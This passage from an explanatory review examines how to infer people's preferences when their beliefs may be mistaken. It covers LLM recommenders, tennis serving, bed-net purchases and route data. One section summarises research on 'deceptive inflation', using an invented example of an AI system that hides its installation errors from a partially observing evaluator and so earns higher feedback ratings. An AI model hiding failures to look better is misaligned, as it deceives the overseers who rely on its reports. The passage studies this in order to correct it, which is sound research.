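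To decode the model's beliefs, the researchers fitted a linear formula that uses the model's internal activations to predict the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities for each of the user's weights. They measured the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and between 0.62 and 0.77 for a uniform guess, depending on the feature. For beliefs after four rounds, the error was 0.25 for the Bayesian-taught model and 0.40 for the version trained on true choices. The researchers could decode little from the untrained model.

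A decodable belief may not affect what the model does. The researchers therefore replaced part of the model's activations with a pattern typical of a strong belief, for example that the user wants a low price, and checked whether the recommendation changed or stayed the same as that belief required. A model whose recommendations were unaffected by the new belief would score about 0.5. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the other version only 0.52.

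In a further test, the researchers calculated the best flight exactly from each model's decoded beliefs. For the Bayesian-taught model, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 84 to 86 per cent, so the model was already using its beliefs about as well as possible. For the model trained on true choices, agreement rose from 69 to 78 per cent, so that model had information about the user that it wasn't using.

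The Bayesian-taught model therefore turns beliefs into recommendations in a nearly Bayesian way, but its beliefs are only approximate. It fails most often when the Bayesian Assistant is uncertain. It also doesn't seem to keep a running posterior that it updates each round. When the researchers blocked the connections that let it read all the rounds together, leaving only a round-by-round path, agreement fell from 84 to 56 per cent. Blocking the round-by-round path instead lowered agreement to 68 per cent.

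Tsvilodub and colleagues also made some of the users' choices random. With one random choice, the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy in the fifth round fell from 81 to 68 per cent, and with three it fell to 42 per cent.

### Keeping several hypotheses about a user

No one can list in advance the tastes of someone who uses a chatbot for months. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) represents these tastes as five weighted hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "prefers concise implementation details". The method uses an existing language model without further training.

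Each time the user chooses between several replies, the method goes through these steps:

- It skips the turn if the choice reveals little about preferences, as with a greeting.
- It revises or replaces hypotheses in the light of the new choice.
- For each hypothesis, a language model scores how much a user of that kind would like each reply.
- Softmax choice turns the scores into the probability of the reply the user chose, and the method multiplies the hypothesis's weight by that probability.
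- If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, the method resamples them. It also merges near-duplicates and fills the free places with new ideas.

The weights follow Bayes' rule within a conversation, although the likelihoods are a language model's guesses. Between conversations the method uses an average instead:

new stored weight = (1 − s) × old stored weight + s × weight at the end of the conversation

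Here, s is larger when the conversation contained more usable choices and ended with less uncertainty. Suppose one of five hypotheses has a stored weight of 0.2 and ends a conversation at 0.8, with the other four at 0.05 each. Its stored weight rises to 0.47 if the conversation contained one usable choice, and to 0.61 if it contained three.

Because the stored weight is an average, it would never rise above 0.8 if two conversations, each starting afresh, both gave the hypothesis 0.8. Multiplying the likelihoods from both conversations would give 0.98. Averaging suits tastes that drift or depend on the topic, but it understates the evidence for a constant taste.

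Shen and colleagues tested the method on 50 people from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies, and on 50 simulated users from another dataset. After 20 turns, it predicted 61 per cent of the real users' choices. The best competing method, which keeps a short list of notes about the user, predicted 54 per cent. For the simulated users, the figures were 38 and 30 per cent. The later turns include fewer people, sometimes only ten, so the exact margins are uncertain.

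The method skipped 49 per cent of turns in PRISM as uninformative. Accuracy fell from 61 to 51 per cent when the researchers made it learn from every turn, and from 61 to 55 per cent when it used only the five current hypotheses, with no memory between conversations.

### Choosing the next question

Whereas HyperTrace learns from the choices a user makes, *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has the language model ask questions, and selects each one for the information it is expected to provide.

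At each turn, the language model lists varied hypotheses about the user that fit the answers so far. A filter then checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer and rejects it if it gave any of those answers a probability below 0.2. The language model next proposes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how a user of each remaining kind would answer them. The method asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

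gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the hypothesis were known

This equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user, but it is easier to compute because a multiple-choice question has only a few answers, while there are too many ways to describe someone's taste in films to list them all.

The second term stops the method from asking irrelevant questions. Suppose two film profiles are equally likely, and a user with the first would say yes to a question about subtitled films with probability 0.9, while a user with the second would say yes with probability 0.1. The gain from asking is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The answer to a question about ice cream might be just as unpredictable, but the gain is zero if users with either profile would say yes with the same probability. Several earlier methods used only the first term and would rate the two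 questions equally.

The first test of the method used the game of 20 Questions, where the target is a known fact. With GPT-4o as the questioner, the method identified 86 of 100 celebrities, compared with 45 when the model chose its questions freely. The filter was needed because language models often fail to take earlier answers into account. After being told that the target was male, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Without the filter, GPT-4o's score fell from 86 to 52.

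To test how well the method learns preferences, Choudhury and colleagues used one language model to write 200 taste profiles from real film ratings and another to answer questions as each user would. After five questions, the method's film recommendations got higher ratings than those of the simpler methods. The model playing the user also gave the ratings, so the test shows a better match to a written profile but doesn't show whether real viewers would enjoy the films more.

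The filter is also cruder than Bayes' rule because it gives every surviving hypothesis the same weight. A hypothesis that gave the user's answer a probability of 0.25 counts as much as one that gave it 0.95, whereas Bayes' rule would favour the second by 3.8 to 1.

### Users who are wrong about the options

None of these methods allows for a user who is misinformed about the options. Qiu and colleagues' simulated users choose by the true features of each flight. The unreliable users in the follow-up choose at random rather than sensibly based on a false belief. BED-LLM's simulated users have a profile of tastes but no mistaken beliefs. Real people in PRISM may well have picked a reply because they believed a false statement in it, but HyperTrace can explain the choice only by what they like.

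Suppose a traveller doesn't mind stops but wrongly thinks that every stop means collecting and rechecking their luggage, so they pay more for a direct flight five times in a row. An observer considers only two possibilities, and initially treats them as equally likely. Either the traveller dislikes stops, or they are well informed and don't mind them. If the first kind of traveller pays more for a direct flight with probability 0.88 each time, and the second with probability 0.12, the observer ends up favouring a dislike of stops by about 21,000 to 1.

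The observer could also have considered a traveller with the luggage belief, who also chooses direct flights with probability 0.88. If the observer had given this traveller a prior of 0.10 and split the rest equally among the others, the posterior would be 0.82 for a real dislike of stops and 0.18 for the false belief. More choices of the same kind would barely change these figures.

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many rounds, but a false belief biases every choice in the same direction. Accurate predictions would hide the error, as with the noodle-lover who thought the shop was closed, and the traveller would keep wasting money.

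One question about luggage rules could settle the matter. BED-LLM could choose such a question only if some of its hypotheses described what the user believes. If they described only tastes, the question would look as irrelevant as the one about ice cream.

Some tests ask a language model to work out what another agent doesn't know. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, a model watches a learner take a route through a network, then reveals one connection to help the learner find a better route. An ideal teacher infers which connections the learner doesn't know about. But the rewards are marked on the network, so the model doesn't also have to infer the learner's preferences.

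### Feedback from people who misjudge what an AI did

The same problem arises when people rate an AI system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of outputs. An algorithm infers a reward function from their comparisons, and developers then train the system to maximise that reward. The people comparing outputs are the agents whose preferences the algorithm infers, and their beliefs are about what the AI system did.

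In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when evaluators see only part of a system's behaviour. They assume that an evaluator chooses between two runs of the system by softmax over each run's expected value, given what the evaluator saw. An algorithm designed as if the evaluator saw everything wrongly treats these expected values as the true ones.

For example, suppose an AI system installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. Using made-up numbers, suppose also that a working installation is worth 4 to the evaluator, a failed one is worth 0, and alpha is 1.

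| What the system did | Evaluator's probability of success | Value the evaluator expects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and hid the error messages | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Failed and showed the error messages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeded, with confusing warnings in the log | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Succeeded, then spent effort worth 0.5 on proving it | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the open one with probability 0.97, and to the success with confusing warnings with probability 0.60. Given enough comparisons like these, an algorithm that ignores the evaluator's beliefs would infer that hiding errors is the best thing the system can do. The evaluator has been careful and honest, but more feedback of the same kind would only reinforce this conclusion.

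Lang and colleagues call this problem deceptive inflation, because the system learns to make its performance look better than it is. The last row illustrates a second problem, overjustification, in which the system learns to waste effort making a good impression. Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, standard training on such feedback must lead to at least one of the two problems.

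An algorithm that is given the evaluator's beliefs can correct the error. The comparison between the two failures shows a difference of 3.6 in expected value. Given the evaluator's 0.9 probability that the first run succeeded, and the assumption that a hidden failure is as bad as an open one, the algorithm can divide 3.6 by 0.9 to recover the true value of 4. It then ranks the success with confusing warnings first. If it used a probability of 0.6 by mistake, it would infer a value of 6, confusing belief with preference as in the noodle shop example.

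Even exact knowledge of an evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to infer their values. Suppose the algorithm knows that the evaluator always takes a clean log to mean a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of hidden failure, but doesn't know how bad the evaluator considers a hidden failure. An evaluator who values success at 4 and hidden failure at 0 expects a value of 3.6 from a clean log, and so does one who values both at 3.6. If success and hidden failure always produce the same clean log, the algorithm can't distinguish these evaluators, however many comparisons they make. Lang and colleagues show that feedback determines the values in some settings, up to a constant that makes no difference, but leaves this kind of ambiguity in others.

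In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider how to obtain a model of an evaluator's beliefs. Because an exact model is hard to get, they describe a weaker requirement, called covering, under which the model must be rich enough to represent the evaluator's beliefs but need not match them exactly. They suggest adapting a large AI model so that its internal representations mimic the evaluator's beliefs, then using those representations to infer values from feedback.

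This proposal is preliminary, and the flight experiments suggest one way it could fail. The version of Gemma trained on true choices had decodable beliefs that hardly affected its recommendations. Researchers who decode an evaluator's supposed beliefs from an AI model would also need to check that those beliefs explain the evaluator's ratings. For example, they could show evaluators the missing part of the log and see whether the ratings change as the belief model predicts.

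## Field data, where the true preferences are unknown

Researchers can't look up the preferences of a real driver, shopper or tennis player, as they can for a simulated agent they built. As earlier sections showed, predicting choices accurately or observing more choices of the same kind may not be enough to identify those preferences. Field researchers therefore supplement the observed choices. They may assume what people want, ask people what they believe, or control the situation themselves. How far to trust their estimates depends largely on what they add.

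### Tennis players, whose goal seems obvious

In tennis, one player serves for a whole game, and the first player to take at least four points with a lead of two wins it. Before each serve, the server chooses whether to aim to the receiver's left, right or body. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) assumed that servers want only to win the game, and used this assumption to infer servers' beliefs about each direction.

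The data come from the Match Charting Project, a public database of play-by-play records. Anderson and colleagues downloaded 3,587 matches played between 1970 and 2018, containing 548,302 serves. They focused on ten pairings of top players on hard courts, each with 1,050 to 2,372 serves.

For each direction, a server needs to know how likely the serve is to land in and how likely the server is to win the point if it does. The results of past serves give estimates of the true probabilities. The server's choices give estimates of the probabilities the server believes, which are those that would make the choices close to the best available.

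Good servers vary their direction so that the receiver can't anticipate it. But if a server chooses well, the directions must be about equally good, because otherwise the server could win more games by using the better one more often. For most of the pairings, the results showed that the directions were not equally good.

Suppose a player wins 70 per cent of points when serving to the left and 64 per cent when serving to the right, but uses both serves equally often. The player may not know about the difference, or may choose too randomly to exploit it. If alpha were 100, a player who knew these percentages would serve left more than 99 per cent of the time. If alpha were 5, the same player would serve left only 57 per cent of the time. Anderson and colleagues estimated that noise played a small role, so they attributed the poor choices mainly to false beliefs.

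They also calculated how often each server would win with the best choice of direction, if the receiver did not adapt.

| Server and receiver | Games the server won | Games won under the inferred beliefs | Games won with the best directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 94% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |

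The possible gains are large because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. If a server's share of points won rises from 50 to 55 per cent, their share of games won rises from 50 to 62 per cent.

The inferred beliefs in the table depend on the assumption that servers plan the whole game ahead. Under that assumption, Murray's choices make sense only if he expected to win far fewer games than he did. Models with less foresight usually fitted better. In one, the server considers only the current point, including the possible second serve, and in another only the current serve. One of these two fitted best for seven of the ten pairings, and the whole-game model fitted best for only one. An observer who overestimates how far ahead someone plans can infer a false belief that the person doesn't hold.

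However, limited foresight does not explain most of the lost games. If a server knew the true probabilities, planning one point at a time instead of the whole game would lower the share of games they won by at most about one percentage point.

The estimates also assume that a server has no lasting private information, such as an injury that makes one serve painful. Anderson and colleagues argue that their strategies would still win more games on average, but acknowledge that only a field experiment could confirm this. In a real match, receivers would notice the change and adapt, so the gains would probably be smaller.

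### A taste for long rallies

Even the assumption that players only want to win is open to question. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used records from the same project to study how much risk servers take. A risky serve is more likely to win the point at once but also more likely to miss. Dupuy's model lets players value a point more if they win it in a rally:

value of a serving strategy = P(winning the point) + w × P(winning it in a rally)

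If w is zero, the player cares only about winning. The estimate of w was positive for 119 of 151 players and statistically distinguishable from zero for 76 of those. Dupuy calculates that if w were zero, players' match win rate would be 2.4 percentage points higher, and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would be about $33,000 higher.

The model assumes that players know their own chances and maximise perfectly, so any excess caution has to come from a preference. But a player who misjudges those chances could serve just as cautiously. Suppose a safe second serve lands in 95 per cent of the time. When it does, the player wins the point outright 12 per cent of the time and wins it in a rally another 40 per cent. A risky serve lands in 85 per cent of the time, and the player then wins outright 25 per cent of the time and in a rally another 35 per cent. Overall, the player wins 49.4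 per cent of points with the safe serve and 51 per cent with the risky one.

A well-informed player who only wants to win takes the risky serve. A player with the same goal who wrongly thinks that this serve lands in only 80 per cent of the time expects to win 48 per cent of points with it, and so plays safe. A well-informed player who values a rally win 25 per cent more than a quick one also plays safe. If Dupuy's model left out the second player's false belief, it would infer a w of at least 0.19 for that player, who doesn't care how they win.

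Dupuy cites players' remarks about enjoyment and their training habits as evidence for the preference. Top players spend about 90 per cent of their practice on baseline rallies, although servers win roughly 45 per cent of their points on serves that don't come back. The remarks are some evidence, but the training habits are weaker evidence, because players who only wanted to win would also need to practise rallies.

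Anderson and colleagues assume they know what players prefer and infer that players hold false beliefs, while Dupuy assumes that players' beliefs are true and infers an extra preference. Both could be right, because a serve's direction and its risk are separate choices. A coach could help tell the explanations apart by showing players their true chances. Players who had misjudged the risk would then probably change their serves, while those who enjoy rallies would probably not.

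### Asking people what they believe

Researchers can ask people what they believe instead of assuming rational expectations. The economist Charles Manski argued for this in *Measuring Expectations* (2004), and said surveys should ask people for their expectations as probabilities. In the noodle shop example, the observer would ask the agent how likely the shop was to be open. An observer who trusted the answer could then work out how much the agent liked noodles.

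Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, used a survey of people's beliefs to study why poor households in rural Odisha, India, often didn't buy insecticide-treated bed nets. In 2007, interviewers asked people to hold up zero to ten fingers to show how likely an adult was to catch malaria within a year if they slept without a net, under an untreated net, or under a treated one.

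About three-quarters of the respondents thought that someone without a net would certainly catch malaria, and a similar share thought that regular use of a treated net would certainly prevent it. On average they expected an episode of malaria to cost a working man's household 2,919 rupees. A single net cost 173 rupees on credit, or about three and a half days' wages for a farm labourer. Even so, almost half of the 566 households didn't buy one.

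The nets needed fresh insecticide every six months. Buyers could pay for each treatment when it was due, or choose a contract that included two treatments.

| Contract | Price of a single net | Nets re-treated after 6 months | Nets re-treated after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net alone, with re-treatment at 15 rupees each time | 173 rupees | 36% | 19% |
| Net with two re-treatments | 203 rupees | 92% | 84% |

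Mahajan and colleagues explain these choices with a model of present bias. It applies ordinary exponential discounting, then multiplies the value of everything in the future by one further factor. A household with a factor of 1 is consistent over time, and one with a lower factor gives extra weight to the present. Inconsistent households can be Naive, like Alice, or Sophisticated, like Beth.

The stated beliefs help measure this factor because a belief about malaria affects today's purchase only through what the household expects to happen later. Suppose two groups of households are alike except that one expects a net to prevent twice as much malaria. If the groups are almost equally likely to buy nets, neither can be giving much weight to the future. This reasoning fails if people who care more about their health also learn more about nets, because the groups would then differ in their preferences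 as well as their beliefs.

Decisions about re-treatment help distinguish the types. A Naive household may buy a net expecting to pay for treatments that it will later skip, while a Sophisticated one allows for skipping them when it decides whether to buy. The researchers also used survey questions that offered a choice between payments at different dates. In one, 60 per cent of respondents preferred 10 rupees in one month to 16 rupees in four months. About a quarter reversed at least one such preference when both payments moved three months further away. In the model, a reversal is evidence of a household's type but does not prove it.

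Mahajan and colleagues estimate that about a third of the households were time-consistent, half were Naive and a sixth were Sophisticated. The present-bias factor was 0.06 for Naive households and 0.16 for Sophisticated ones. To a Naive household, a guaranteed future saving of 2,919 rupees is therefore worth only 175 rupees today, slightly more than the price of one net.

In Odisha, Naive households were more likely than Sophisticated ones to choose the contract that included re-treatments. It would often have been wrong to infer from this choice that a household foresaw its own lapses, although researchers often interpret such choices that way, much as an observer might interpret Beth's detour.

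### How firm are the estimates for the nets?

The shares of the three types are less certain than they seem, because the study used a formula that ties them together. For households with the same survey result, the formula is

consistent = s², Naive = 2 × s × (1 − s), Sophisticated = (1 − s)²

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers estimate from the data. The share of Naive households can never exceed one half under this formula, and the reported estimate is close to that limit. If s is the same for all households and a third of them are consistent, the formula makes 49 per cent Naive and 18 per cent Sophisticated. The reported split between Naive and Sophisticated households may therefore owe a good deal to the formula. The study's general theory doesn't need this restriction, but the researchers simplified the model because their sample was small.

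A shortage of cash could also look like present bias. The model treats 15 rupees as equally valuable to households with and without cash. A household with no cash on the day of the treatment visit might want the treatment very much and still be unable to pay.

The model does allow households to be misinformed, because it uses their stated beliefs whether or not these are correct, and this makes a large difference to the estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a net reduces the risk of an episode by 15 percentage points a year, and that a household was only just willing to pay 173 rupees for one. A researcher who assumed that the household knew the true reduction would calculate an expected saving of 438 rupees and infer a present-bias factor of about 0.4. If the household instead believed that the net was certain to prevent an episode, the correct factor would be 0.06.

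The opposite error is also possible. Most people held up zero, five or ten fingers, so ten may have meant "very likely" rather than "certain". If respondents exaggerated the benefits of nets, the model would overstate how much they neglected the future. The interviews also took place about six months before the sale, with an information campaign about nets in between, so some beliefs may have changed by the time people had to choose.

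### Tasks that an experimenter controls

Experimenters can't survey an animal, but they can control its task and so know exactly which assumptions about the task would be correct. Wu, Schrater, Pitkow and colleagues use this in a method called inverse rational control. They assume that an animal acts rationally given its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong, and search for the combination of assumptions and rewards that best explains its behaviour.

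Suppose food appears in a closed box with a chance of 0.1 each minute and stays there until an animal opens the box. The animal values the food at 10 and the effort of opening the box at -4. If it opens the box as soon as the expected food is worth the effort, it should wait until the chance of food reaches 0.4, which takes five minutes, but the experimenter sees it wait ten minutes.

The animal may think that food has only a 0.05 chance of appearing each minute. Or it may know the true chance but find opening the box harder, with an effort penalty of 6.5. Either explanation predicts a wait of ten minutes. If the experimenter doubles the amount of food, and this doubles its value to the animal, the mistaken animal should wait five minutes, while the one that dislikes the effort should wait four. An observer who assumed that the animal understood the task would attribute the whole delay to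 effort.

In *Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes* (2020), Wu and colleagues applied the method to simulated agents that foraged with mistaken assumptions, and recovered those assumptions from the agents' behaviour. This supports using the method on agents that act rationally on their beliefs. Real animals may also forget, lose interest or follow a habit, and a researcher whose model omits these traits might mistake their effects for false beliefs.

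### Routes from 110 million trips

Large companies have far more data than these studies, but usually less information about what each person believed. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found is a 2024 study by Barnes and colleagues of 110 million Google Maps trips. They fitted a model with 360 million parameters to how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

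Such an improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the model found what travellers want. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that flexible models' estimates may partly reflect errors in the location data, unavailable roads or congestion. Researchers also can't see which routes a traveller considered. According to the paper, predicting unseen trips tests how well a model predicts similar trips. Testing whether it has recovered preferences requires an intervention, such as a new toll or a road closure, or data from agents whose preferences are known. Tran and colleagues found little evidence of this kind for real transport networks.

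Route models usually assume that travellers know the roads. Suppose a new bridge saves five minutes, but only one driver in five has heard of it. With alpha at 0.5 per minute, 92 per cent of the drivers who know about the bridge use it, so it carries 18 per cent of all drivers. A model that assumes everyone knows about the bridge would infer from this low share that drivers dislike the bridge as much as eight extra minutes of driving.

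A navigation app based on that estimate would advise against the bridge, so many drivers would never find out how much time it saves. Data from more trips of the same kind would not correct the estimate, but the company could correct it by suggesting the bridge to a random sample of drivers and telling them the expected travel times. If most of them took it, the low traffic was not evidence that drivers disliked the bridge.

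### Clicks and return visits

Websites record more choices than surveys can, but a click is often poor evidence of what someone wants. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that people also click to explore or compare. For each action in a shopping session, their method uses a language model to reconstruct what else was on the page and then propose several explanations of the choice. It combines these explanations into a written profile of the shopper.

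The researchers tested the profiles on Amazon shopping sessions from people who had also given interviews and completed surveys and personality tests, so they could check the profiles against more than clicks. Profiles inferred from behaviour did at least as well as profiles based on people's own accounts in tests that included predicting their next actions and their attitudes to shopping. This is good evidence that the profiles contain useful information about people, although people can misreport their attitudes.

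The method uses "beliefs" to mean statements about a shopper's preferences, traits or intentions, not about whether the shopper is right about a product. It can therefore represent someone who compares ten phone chargers before choosing one, but it does not explicitly represent someone's mistaken belief that the cheapest one fits their phone. If it leaves out that mistake, it may infer that the shopper cares mostly about price.

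Other work tries to separate lasting value from impulse by looking at whether people come back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) models each visit as the result of earlier ones. Content that people click on impulsively may bring them back soon, but its effect fades faster than that of content they find valuable.

For example, suppose a sensational video initially adds 0.5 visits a day, and its effect halves every day. A useful video initially adds 0.2 visits a day, but its effect halves every ten days. On the first day, the sensational video brings 0.36 extra visits and the useful one 0.19. In the long run, the sensational video brings 0.7 extra visits and the useful one 2.9. A site that judged the videos by clicks, or by visits on the following day, would wrongly recommend the sensational one.

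Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, so the tests don't show whether return visits track what people value. Fred, the smoker, returns to cigarettes every day even though he wants to quit. Someone who trusts a site's false investment tips may also return every week for years, and a model that leaves out the false belief would count each visit as evidence that the tips are valuable. The site's operators would learn more by checking whether the person still came back after learning that the tips were wrong.
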